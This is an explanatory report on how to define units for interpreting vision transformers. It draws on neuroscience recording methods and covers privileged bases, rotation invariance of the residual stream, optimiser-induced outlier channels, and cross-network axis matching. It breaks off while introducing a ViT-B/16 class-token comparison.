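# What counts as a unit when interpreting a vision transformer

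## What a recorded neuron is, and what can be measured inside a vision transformer

A vision transformer (ViT) is an artificial neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. People use ViTs to classify images, find objects in them and provide visual input to larger AI systems. It is much less clear what the numbers inside a trained ViT represent than what the network can do, and researchers studying this have borrowed many of their methods from visual neuroscience. A neuroscientist shows an animal a series of images, records one cell in its brain, and reports which images made the cell fire and which part of the visual field affected its response.

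Doing the same with a ViT requires first deciding what takes the place of the cell. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) studied how ViTs respond to striped patterns at different angles in *IRIS*. They point out that neuroscientists define this kind of selectivity for single computational units, "a notion transformer representations do not straightforwardly admit", and they measured three different things. Here, a *unit* is any quantity that an analyst treats as one item with its own response to each stimulus. Before looking inside the network, it helps to see why the choice is easy in the brain.

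### What an electrode or a microscope records

A neuron collects input from other cells. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down its output fibre, the axon. A fine metal electrode next to the cell picks up the spikes. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, used sharpened tungsten wires to record spikes from anaesthetised cats. The striate cortex, or V1, is the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. They recorded from several hundred cells and studied 45 of them thoroughly, for two to nine hours each. Under constant light, a cell fired between 0.1 and 10 times a second, and its response to a stimulus was the rise or fall from that rate.

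Even identifying what an electrode has recorded takes some inference. Hubel and Wiesel had to argue that the spikes they recorded came from cell bodies and not from incoming fibres passing the electrode. They based this on differences in firing pattern and in the response to diffuse light.

Calcium imaging is less direct. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, a fluorescent indicator inside the cell brightens, and a microscope records the brightness of many cells at once. The recorded trace is a smoothed and distorted version of the spikes. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*, compared the two signals in matched populations of mouse neurons and found that the method changed how selective single neurons appeared to be. *Three-dimensional mapping of microcircuit correlation structure* quantifies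 this effect in a small sample of five cells in mouse V1. Imaging recovered every cell's preferred orientation to within 5 degrees, but for the two most sharply tuned cells its estimate of tuning width was off by 13 and 15 degrees. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*, state that neither imaging nor electrophysiology gives complete and unbiased information about the underlying population.

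Neuroscientists often argue about how well a trace follows a cell, but rarely about which thing is the cell, because a cell is one physical object. In *Pyramidal Cells Make Specific Connections onto Smooth (GABAergic) Neurons*, researchers imaged a mouse neuron's responses to moving stripes, then filled the same neuron with a tracer and examined its axon under light and electron microscopes.

A recorded neuron also remains the same neuron when the stimuli change, and even when the equipment does. *Benchmarking miniaturized microscopy against two-photon calcium imaging using single-cell orientation tuning* identified the same 488 neurons under two microscopes, and the sizes of their responses correlated at about 0.6 between the two.

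A cell also has one output and its own threshold. The spikes that the electrode records are the ones that travel down the axon to other cells. An analyst can compute a mixture, such as half of cell A's firing rate plus half of cell B's, but no threshold acts on that sum unless a third cell computes it, and then the third cell is the unit.

### Receptive fields and tuning curves

*Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) defines a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, over which one can influence the cell's firing. Hubel and Wiesel mapped these fields by moving a small spot of light around and marking where it raised the firing rate (excitatory) or suppressed it (inhibitory). In practice, a map also records how strong the influence is.

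They classed 233 of their 303 cells as "simple". In a simple cell the excitatory and inhibitory regions lie side by side with straight borders between them. Light adds up within a region, the two kinds of region cancel each other, and the map is good enough to predict roughly how the cell will respond to other shapes. (For 117 of the 233 the map is less certain, because Hubel and Wiesel studied those cells mainly with moving stimuli.)

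A toy version shows how the prediction works. Take a field of nine squares with these weights:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad r=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,s_{ij}\Big)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if square $(i,j)$ is lit and 0 if it is dark, and $r$ is the response. A spot on the central square gives 2. A vertical bar down the middle column gives 6. A horizontal bar across the middle row gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and so does lighting the whole field. One of the cells from 1959 behaved just like this: Hubel and Wiesel got a weak response to a small central spot, a strong one to a narrow vertical slit, and nothing at all from a horizontal slit or from a spot that covered the entire field.

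A tuning curve is a unit's response as a function of one property of the stimulus, with the other properties fixed or averaged out. To measure orientation tuning, the experimenter rotates the slit in steps and plots the firing rate against the angle. The angle at the peak is the preferred orientation, and the spread around it is the tuning width. The 1959 cell began to respond as the slit neared vertical, and its response then rose quickly to a maximum.

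A simple cell's receptive field explains its tuning curve, but a cell can have a tuning curve without a usable receptive field map. Hubel and Wiesel classed the remaining 70 cells as "complex". One did not respond to round spots of any size but responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere within a field 3 degrees across. Its orientation tuning is easy to measure, but a map made with spots would have been blank. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* describes the usual model, in which a simple cell applies one linear filter to the image and a complex cell combines the outputs of two or more filters nonlinearly.

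A tuning curve also doesn't show everything a cell responds to. A V1 cell's firing depends on a bar's position as well as its orientation, and often on its direction of movement, so the orientation curve is one slice through a function of several variables. In the prefrontal cortex, many cells have mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to combinations of quite different things, such as which object the animal saw and which task it is doing. Many cells also show no clear tuning to the property being tested. *Three-dimensional mapping of microcircuit correlation structure* found significant orientation tuning in only 32% of 1,454 neurons. It would therefore be unfair to require every unit in a ViT to be cleanly tuned.

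### One image through ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer in several sizes. Its ViT-B/16 model ("Base" size, patches of 16 by 16 pixels) is now old and small, but its layout is still standard and its numbers are convenient.

The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values, which a learned matrix $E$ turns into a vector of 768 numbers. The two numbers are equal by coincidence at this model size. The network puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. It then adds a learned position embedding to every vector, different for each position, which encodes the patch's location. The sequence now has 197 positions, called tokens. Some later ViTs add a few more tokens, called registers, that don't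 belong to any patch.

The sequence then passes through 12 blocks with the same structure and different weights. Writing $z_\ell$ for the 197 by 768 table of numbers after block $\ell$, the whole computation is

$$z_0=[x_{\text{class}};\ x^1E;\ \dots;\ x^{196}E]+E_{\text{pos}}$$

$$z'_\ell=\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1},\qquad z_\ell=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))+z'_\ell,\qquad \ell=1,\dots,12$$

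$$y=\mathrm{LN}(z_{12}^{0})$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread and then applies learned adjustments. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only step that moves information between tokens. Each of its 12 heads computes three vectors of 64 numbers for every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head compares each token's query with every token's key, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

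$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(qk^{\top}/\sqrt{64}\right),\qquad \text{output}=Av$$

A final matrix maps the outputs of the 12 attention heads (12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token) back into the token's vector. From the first block on, every token can use information from every other token, so the architecture does not restrict a unit to a small patch of the image the way the eye's wiring restricts a V1 cell.

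The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each of the 197 tokens separately, using the same weights for all of them. It expands a token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinearity called GELU to each one, and projects the result back down to 768. GELU passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero, so it behaves like a soft threshold. Its 3,072 outputs are the MLP neurons.

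As the plus signs in the block equations show, each attention or MLP layer adds its output to a token's vector rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They showed that in language models the heads of a layer also add their outputs independently, and the same algebra holds here. Leaving aside constant bias terms, a token's vector at the end of ViT-B/16 is the sum of 157 contributions: the starting vector and the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. A classifier then takes the class token's final vector, $y$, as input.

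The patch tokens keep a lot of local content despite the mixing. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph fed each patch token of a trained ViT into the classifier meant for the class token. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the classifier labeled the cat patches "cat" and the toilet patches "toilet".

### Counting the candidates

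Software can save any intermediate value in a ViT, with no electrode noise and no cells missing from the sample. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), for example, provides tools for doing this in more than 75 vision and video models. The difficulty is choosing among several kinds of value.

| Candidate unit | How many in ViT-B/16 | What one image yields for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Channel (one coordinate of the residual stream) | 768 | 197 numbers at each layer |
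| Token-by-channel entry (one channel at one token) | 151,296 per layer | 1 number |
| MLP neuron | 3,072 per layer, 36,864 in all | 197 numbers |
| Attention head | 12 per layer, 144 in all | 197 vectors and a 197 by 197 table of weights |
| Direction (a weighted combination of coordinates) | unlimited | 197 numbers at each layer |

The number of token-by-channel entries depends on the image size as well as the network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 197 × 768 = 151,296 entries per layer, but usually fine-tuned at 384 by 384, which gives 577 × 768 = 443,136. The numbers of channels, MLP neurons and heads stay the same. A brain does not grow new neurons when it sees a larger picture, which suggests that an entry is less like a cell than its single value might imply.

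Any list of 768 weights, one per channel, defines a direction. Multiplying each channel's value by its weight and adding the results gives one number per token. A channel is the direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers have to choose which ones to study. A common way is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs with 49,152 directions on 768-number activations, 64 times as many directions as channels.

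### Five tests for a unit

Neuroscience never needed a formal test for what counts as a unit, and interpretability research has not agreed on one. The five tests below are this report's own, and later sections apply them to each candidate. A candidate has to pass the first two before anyone can draw a tuning curve for it. The other three bear on whether we can learn anything about the network from the curve.

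1. The unit gives one scalar response per stimulus. A cell gives a spike count. Among the candidates only the token-by-channel entry does this directly. A channel or an MLP neuron gives 197 numbers, which an analyst has to pool into one (by averaging, for instance), and a head gives whole vectors.

2. The unit has a fixed identity, so that an analyst can find the same item again for the next image. An index such as "MLP neuron 1,204 in block 7" settles this formally. It is less clear for a token-by-channel entry, whose token stays at one grid position while the object in the picture moves.

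3. The unit's axis is not arbitrary under rotation. If one can rotate the coordinates, adjust the neighbouring weights to match and get the same output for every image, then a tuning curve measured on the original axes may describe a labelling convention. Elhage and colleagues argue that the residual stream is in this position, though the Anthropic researchers behind *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* report that trained transformers depart from the theory.

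4. The unit is selective for one thing. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and one possible cause is superposition, the packing of more features into a vector than it has dimensions. Cells with mixed selectivity fail this test as well, so a failure here weakens a candidate without ruling it out.

5. The unit recurs in independently trained networks. Two ViTs that start from different random weights and see the same data should both contain it, or else it may be an accident of one training run. For cells the standard is looser than it sounds. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from forty cats, and what recurred from cat to cat was the simple cell as a type, with its parallel regions and its preferred angle. Nobody expects to find a particular cell of one cat again in another.

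## Privileged bases: when an axis is more than a choice of coordinates

An analyst can look up the value of channel 300 in a ViT's residual stream for every image and draw a tuning curve. The curve is a fact about the network only if channel 300 differs in some way from an equal mixture of channels 300 and 301. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes a privileged basis when something about the architecture makes those axes special, and reserves the word "neuron" for such axes. Training can make axes special too, so it is more useful to define a *privileged basis* slightly more widely, as a set of axes that the architecture or the training distinguishes from rotated versions of those axes.

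### The rotation argument

Let $R$ be a rotation of the 768-dimensional residual stream, a 768 by 768 matrix that preserves lengths and angles, so $RR^{\top}=I$. Each token's vector is a row, as in the equations for ViT-B/16. The argument that channels are arbitrary depends on three premises.

1. Whatever writes to the stream ends in a linear map or is itself a learned vector. In ViT-B/16 the writers are the patch matrix $E$, the class token, the position embeddings, the output matrix of each attention layer and the second matrix of each MLP. Multiply all of them (and their biases) by $R$ on the right, and each contribution arrives rotated.

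2. Between layers the stream only adds. Rotated contributions add up to the rotated total, since $aR+bR=(a+b)R$.

3. Whatever reads the stream begins with a linear map. The readers are the query, key and value matrices, the first matrix of each MLP, and the classifier. Multiply each by $R^{\top}$ on the left and the rotation cancels:

$$(zR)(R^{\top}W)=zW$$

Every query, key, value and MLP neuron then has the same value as before, and so does the network's output for every possible image. All the channels have changed. (Elhage and colleagues make the same argument for word embeddings with any invertible matrix $M$ and its inverse. For a ViT, rotations are the right case because layer normalisation depends on a vector's length.)

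A two-channel example shows how this changes a tuning curve. Suppose a token's vector is (1, 0) for horizontal stripes and (0, 1) for vertical ones, so channel 1 looks like a perfect detector of horizontal stripes. Rotating by 45 degrees turns these vectors into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Channel 2 now responds equally to both patterns, and channel 1 responds to them with opposite signs. If a later layer read channel 1 with the weights (1, 0), its weights are rotated too, to (0.71, 0.71), and it still gets 1 for horizontal stripes and 0 for vertical ones. The network still has a direction that detects horizontal stripes, but that direction no longer lines up with any channel.

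So the architecture gives no reason to study one channel rather than a mixture of channels. A trained network might still treat some orientations of its axes differently from others, because training produces only one of infinitely many equivalent networks, and something in the process might favour some of them.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) gives some evidence of how freely a model's basis can be chosen. Oskin trained language models with 12 layers and 768 channels, the same depth and width as ViT-B/16. Two models that started from different random weights held their intermediate content in frames about 90 degrees apart, even after he aligned their outputs. Oskin warns that angles near 90 degrees are easy to get in high dimensions, so the comparison with unrelated frames, which would be about as far apart, matters more than the number. He also drew a basis at random before training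 and added a term to the training objective that rewarded the early and middle layers for using it. The models adopted that basis, and their downstream quality did not change.

### Why an elementwise nonlinearity blocks the rotation

The cancellation works because only addition happens between $R$ and $R^{\top}$. Inside the MLP, a nonlinearity acts on each number separately, so rotating back after it doesn't generally undo a rotation applied before it.

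The simplest such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Applied to the vector (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees anticlockwise, we get (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged because it has no negative entry, and rotating back returns (1, −1). If we rotate clockwise instead, we get (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Applying ReLU to the same vector therefore gives three different answers, depending on the axes.

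GELU, the smoother function in ViT-B/16, behaves similarly. It turns (1, −1) into about (0.84, −0.16), but applying the anticlockwise rotation first and undoing it afterwards gives about (0.92, −0.92).

No cleverer choice of nonlinearity avoids this. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that in two or more dimensions an elementwise function that commutes with every rotation and reflection must be linear. There is a short way to see why. Let $\phi$ be such a function. Flipping all the signs shows that $\phi(0)=0$. Now take the vector $(r,0)$ and rotate it by an angle $t$ to $(r\cos t,\ r\sin t)$. If the order of the two operations doesn't matter, the first coordinate has to satisfy

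$$\phi(r\cos t)=\phi(r)\cos t$$

for every $r$ and $t$, which says that shrinking the input by any factor shrinks the output by the same factor. Only a straight line through the origin does that.

The MLP's hidden layer therefore has an architectural privileged basis, the 3,072 axes along which GELU acts. An analyst can reorder the MLP neurons without changing the function, but can't in general replace two of them with mixtures. Attention heads are similarly constrained because each has its own softmax. An analyst can reorder the heads but not blend them, although some freedom to rotate remains inside each head.

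In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether training responds to these axes by moving them. Most activation functions work along the standard coordinates, so if activations cluster there, the cause could be the function or something about coordinates in general. Bird built activation functions that work along other directions and trained small autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it) with them on handwritten digits and small photographs. His method sweeps a cone through each plane that contains two of the chosen directions and counts the fraction of activation vectors that fall inside. In his main example, the cone reaches about 26 degrees from its centre.

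After training, the count rose and fell during the sweep in step with the activation function's directions. This pattern was absent before training, and a sweep based on the standard coordinates showed almost nothing. Bird measured a layer with no activation function before it, so the function could not have pushed the vectors onto its axes directly. Instead, training had adjusted the encoder's weights to put them there. He also used plain gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation, to exclude other influences. This evidence makes the causal claim fairly convincing for these networks, but they are small, fully connected and very different from a ViT.

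### LayerNorm and LayerScale

A real ViT breaks the third premise slightly, because each layer normalises the stream before reading it. For a token's vector $x$, layer normalisation computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's 768 values, $\odot$ means channel-by-channel multiplication, and the gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ hold one learned number per channel.

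The gain and bias look like the worst offenders, since they treat each channel differently. But a linear map comes straight after them, and it can absorb both. Writing $u$ for the normalised vector before the gain, and $W$ and $b$ for the weights and bias of the next layer,

$$(u\odot\gamma+\beta)W+b=u\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W\big)+\big(\beta W+b\big)$$

An analyst can compute the two brackets on the right once, use them as the new weights and bias, and discard $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The final layer normalisation folds into the classifier in the same way. Dividing by $\sigma$ doesn't privilege any axis either, because after the mean is subtracted, $\sigma$ is the vector's length divided by $\sqrt{768}$, and rotations preserve length.

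The remaining step, subtracting the mean, turns (1, 2, 6) and (11, 12, 16) into the same vector, (−2, −1, 3). It removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), so no layer receives anything that an earlier layer added along that direction. This makes the direction special, and the rotation argument holds exactly only for rotations that leave it fixed. Those still include every rotation of the other 767 dimensions. The all-ones direction also doesn't help in studying channels, because it makes the same angle, about 88 degrees, with every channel axis.

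An analyst can remove even this exception by subtracting the mean from every writer's output in advance, which works because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. RMSNorm, a common replacement for layer normalisation, does not subtract the mean.

Some later ViTs also have LayerScale, which multiplies each layer's output by one learned number per channel before adding it to the stream. Here the neighbouring linear map comes before the multiplication rather than after it:

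$$(hW_{\text{out}}+b_{\text{out}})\odot\lambda=h\,\big(W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\big)+b_{\text{out}}\odot\lambda$$

So LayerScale folds into the layer's output weights and leaves the rotation argument standing.

Folding shows that the function computed by the trained network does not privilege its channels. Gains and scales could still have had an effect during training, when they were separate parameters with one entry per channel, but the optimiser is the main suspected cause of any channel preference in the learned weights.

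### Adam and the axes that training singles out

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights by a multiple of the gradient. If one rotates the weights, the gradient rotates with them and so does the step. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of its square. It then changes that weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

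where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Squaring and dividing one weight at a time are elementwise nonlinear operations, so a rotation can't pass through Adam for the same reason that it can't pass through ReLU.

Take two weights with the gradient (4, 3). SGD steps along (4, 3), whatever the coordinates. In Adam's first step $m/\sqrt{v}$ is 1 for any positive gradient, large or small, so Adam steps along (1, 1). Now choose rotated coordinates in which the same gradient is (5, 0). Adam steps along (1, 0), which in the old coordinates is (0.8, 0.6). That is the direction of the gradient, and a different update from the first one. (The minus sign reverses all these steps and changes nothing in the comparison.)

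Changing the axes Adam works in can slow a ViT's training considerably. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) left the networks unchanged but rotated the gradients before passing them to Adam, then rotated Adam's updates back. With one random rotation of the whole parameter space, a small ViT trained 96% more slowly on ImageNet. The slowdown was 16% for the language model GPT-2 and minimal for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. These rotations mix weights from different layers, though, which is far more drastic than rotating the residual stream. The experiment also measured training speed rather than what any channel responds to.

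Evidence about the channels comes mostly from language models. Tim Dettmers found that in large language models, a few residual-stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. That is odd if the axes are arbitrary, because a large feature in a random direction would spread over all the channels and show up as a small value in each. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the cause in a 200-million-parameter language model with 1,280 channels. They found 20 to 60 outlier channels in a typical layer, counting a channel as an outlier if it ever exceeded 6 in absolute value over a batch of 128 sequences.

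They also wanted a measure that did not depend on a threshold, and chose kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest:

$$\mathrm{kurt}(x)=\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4}$$

They computed it over the $d=1280$ values of one token and averaged over many tokens. If features point in random directions relative to the channels, the values should look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3. After a random rotation of the same activations it was almost exactly 3. (A value above 3 is evidence of special axes. A value of 3 doesn't rule them out.)

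They then ruled out possible causes one by one. They replaced layer normalisation with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has a single gain for all channels. The model performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed. To test rounding error, they rotated all the weights of a trained model as in the argument above, and the test loss barely changed from about 3.02.

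In their most informative experiment, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah put fixed random rotations into the network before training, wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream. With one shared rotation, the layers still used a common set of coordinates, but these differed from the stream's. Kurtosis in the stream fell to about 3, while the heavy tails reappeared in the layers' coordinates. With a different rotation at every read and write, only small tails remained. Both models trained as well as the original. So the special axes seem to come from many layers whose weights share the same coordinates, and the network does not need them. By elimination, this suggested that the cause was the Adam optimizer, which works in the coordinates of the stored weights, but they said they had not conclusively shown it.

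The direct test is to train the same model with SGD instead of Adam. Two researchers later did this with a 12-million-parameter language model trained on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of children's stories. SGD with momentum took about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 under Adam and stayed at about zero under SGD. *S2D* (2026), a paper on running networks at low numerical precision, relies on similar evidence when it attributes the size of outliers mainly to optimisation.

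This is good evidence that Adam is necessary for the effect in that model, but weaker evidence that it is the whole cause. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, used a related kurtosis, computed from each channel's typical size, which is 1 when all channels are equally large. In one of their language models, it fell from 61.4 to 5.1 when they switched from AdamW, a common variant of Adam, to SOAP, which applies the same kind of update in rotated coordinates. But keeping AdamW and replacing the standard block with one that has no normalisation layers also reduced it, to 12.0. They concluded that the extreme outliers come from an interaction between the normalised architecture and the optimiser. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) also found that under KL-Shampoo, an optimiser that does not treat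 each weight separately, activations in a standard transformer still drifted away from a Gaussian, though more gradually than under AdamW.

Both the 2023 experiments and the comparison with SGD used language models, so carrying the result over to ViTs is an inference. It is a reasonable one because Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained their ViTs with Adam and the mechanism does not depend on words. Some results from other vision networks also support it. In a plain MLP that classified images, He and colleagues found smaller outliers under SGD than under Adam, and *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam raises kurtosis in image-compression networks but SOAP does not. How far a trained ViT's channels depart from random directions has to be measured for each model.

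### Special axes need not be meaningful

People call an axis "privileged" to mean that the architecture singles it out, that training has singled it out, or that a person can say what it represents. Reading the equations is enough to establish the first claim. The second requires measurements on a trained network, and the third requires testing the network with stimuli.

An architecture that privileges an axis doesn't guarantee that training will use it. Elhage and colleagues note that under their own definition, the nonlinearity encourages features to align with neurons, but often they don't. Superposition is one possible reason. Even in Bird's networks, which aligned unusually well, the learned vectors clustered around only some of the available axes. Some planes captured around 90% of the data at their peak, and many captured almost none.

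Training can also single out an axis that carries little information about the input. The standard example is a *massive activation*, a coordinate with an enormous value that hardly depends on the input. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) identifies these by a few dimensions that stay large for any input. Suppose a ViT channel has the value 200 for every image. It would dominate any measure of outliers, and a random rotation would spread it across all the channels, so its axis is certainly privileged. But its orientation tuning curve would be flat. The channel may well do something useful inside the network, but the tuning curve would not show what.

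Some privileged axes can be interpreted. In an autoencoder trained on small photographs, Bird found one that was strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs, horses and deer. He tentatively interpreted it as separating woodland from sky and water. He chose this example by hand, and other axes in the same network showed no such pattern.

An axis can also be meaningful without being privileged. A ViT that sorts images into 1,000 classes has one classifier weight vector per class, and the vector for "cat" is a direction in the residual stream with an obvious meaning. If the stream is rotated, the cat direction rotates too, and it need not lie near any channel before or after. Guda, in a 2026 post about language models, calls the corresponding direction for the predicted word a privileged anchor. That use of "privileged" is defensible, but the direction changes with the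 prediction, so it doesn't provide a fixed set of axes or support reading channels one at a time.

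## Residual-stream channels as units

A residual-stream channel passes the first two tests for a unit once an analyst reduces its 197 values per image to one. The third test is harder to pass, because the architecture would work equally well with the channels rotated. Training could still settle on particular axes, perhaps because of Adam. If it did so consistently, two ViTs that started from different random weights would end up with the same axes. Channel 300 of one network would then have a counterpart in the other, perhaps channel 512, that responds similarly to every image.

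Researchers test this by pairing the units of two networks and comparing how well the pairs agree before and after a rotation.

### Matching the axes of two networks

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared independently trained networks neuron by neuron. One of its methods matched each neuron in one network with a single neuron in the other. Later researchers added the rotation. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with the rotation in which one network is the source, the other is the target, and both receive the same stimuli.

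1. On a training set of stimuli, compute the correlation $\rho$ between every source unit and every target unit. For each target unit $j$, choose the source unit $i(j)$ with the strongest correlation, whether positive or negative.

2. Keep these pairs and compute their correlations again on stimuli that played no part in the choice. The score is the average over the $d_Y$ target units:

$$s=\frac{1}{d_Y}\sum_{j=1}^{d_Y}\sigma_j\,\rho\big(X^{\text{test}}_{i(j)},\,Y^{\text{test}}_{j}\big)$$

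Here $X_i$ and $Y_j$ are the responses of a source unit and a target unit, and $\sigma_j$ is the sign (1 or −1) of their correlation in training.

3. Multiply the source responses by a random rotation and repeat both steps. Do this for several rotations and average the scores.

The held-out stimuli matter because step 1 picks the best match from many candidates. With only 100 images, the best of 768 source units unrelated to the target would still correlate with it at about 0.33 by chance.

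A rotation leaves all distances between stimuli unchanged, so the rotated source contains the same information on different axes. Suppose brightness and redness vary independently and equally over a set of images, and networks X and Y each have one channel for brightness and one for redness, but in opposite orders. Every channel in Y matches a channel in X perfectly, so the score is 1. Rotating X by 45 degrees makes each of its channels an equal mixture of brightness and redness, and the score drops to 0.71. The average score over all rotation angles is 0.90. If training had instead left Y's channels at a random angle to X's, the score on X's own axes would also be 0.90 on average, and rotating X would make no systematic difference.

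The evidence for shared axes is therefore the drop in score after rotation, since a high score alone is weak evidence. The rotated score depends on the data. With 768 independent and equally strong features, the best partner after a random rotation would correlate at only about 0.12. Real activations usually have a few strong patterns that appear in almost any mixture of channels, which keeps the rotated score higher.

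Studies match units by slightly different rules. De Varda and colleagues let several target units share one source unit, which also works for networks of different widths. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, used a permutation score, which requires a strict one-to-one pairing, and compared it with two looser scores. The Procrustes score allows any rotation or reflection of the source before comparing, and the linear score allows any linear map. If two networks have a high Procrustes score but their permutation score is no higher in their own axes than in other axes, they have learned similar content in unrelated coordinates.

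Axis matching can't detect every privileged axis. Correlation subtracts the mean, so it misses a massive activation that is the same for every image. An axis can also be privileged in one network without recurring in another. Axis matching tests only whether channels in different networks respond to stimuli in similar ways, which is what matters for tuning curves.

### Convolutional networks share axes

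The clearest positive results come from convolutional networks, which slide learned filters over the image and usually apply ReLU to each filter's output. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tested whether training leads such networks to a common basis or each network's basis is arbitrary. It reports that the axes of early and late layers agreed more than expected by chance between networks with different starting weights, architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and training sets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs).

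*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) extended the comparison to brains, using recordings from several brain systems and deep convolutional networks trained on natural sensory stimuli. Axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. These axes also had practical advantages, such as fewer active neurons and less downstream wiring. According to de Varda and colleagues, the study covered vision and hearing, and the original axes came much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models do.

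Kapoor and colleagues trained pairs of convolutional networks on ImageNet from different random weights. They then computed the permutation score in every convolutional layer, using each filter's value at the centre of the image. Each range below runs from the lowest-scoring layer to the highest.

| Network | Score on its own axes | Score after a random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 |
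| ResNet50 | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 |
| VGG16 | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 |
| VGG19 | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 |

They describe the loss in ResNet18 as a drop of roughly 10 to 202%, presumably relative to the rotated score, since a positive score can't drop by more than 100% of its original value. The effect is large, and it also appeared in ResNet50 networks trained without labels, where rotation lowered the mean score by about 15%. On CIFAR-100 it was smaller, and in at least one ResNet50 layer the rotated score was slightly higher.

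An earlier study gives less support to shared axes. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, matched neurons between ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and widened the networks up to 32 times. Infinitely wide networks should in theory agree perfectly, because randomness in the starting weights averages out, but the measured agreement hardly changed with width and stayed far from 1. At every width except the narrowest, two untrained networks agreed better than two trained ones.

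These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different baselines. Agreement can be well short of perfect and still fall further after a rotation. The results do conflict on untrained networks, which Kapoor and colleagues found scored consistently lower than trained ones. The two groups used different networks and slightly different measures (Brown and colleagues added up covariances, which gives more weight to neurons that vary strongly), and either difference could explain the conflict.

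Brown and colleagues also tested whether a convolutional network could work with arbitrary axes. They took one with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated the values entering the first layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same with the second layer, and so on. Accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had random weights, which suggests that the later layers could not undo the rotations. So the network's function depends on its axes, although a second training run can arrive at different axes that work equally well.

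All of this concerns units that have their own nonlinearity. In a ViT, the closest equivalent of a convolutional filter's output after ReLU is an MLP neuron, but a residual-stream channel has no nonlinearity of its own.

### The class token of ViT-B/16

Kapoor and colleagues also ran the comparison on ViT-B/16. They trained several copies on ImageNet from different random weights and compared the class token's vector at each layer. Their units are therefore the 768 channels of the residual stream, read at one of the 197 tokens.

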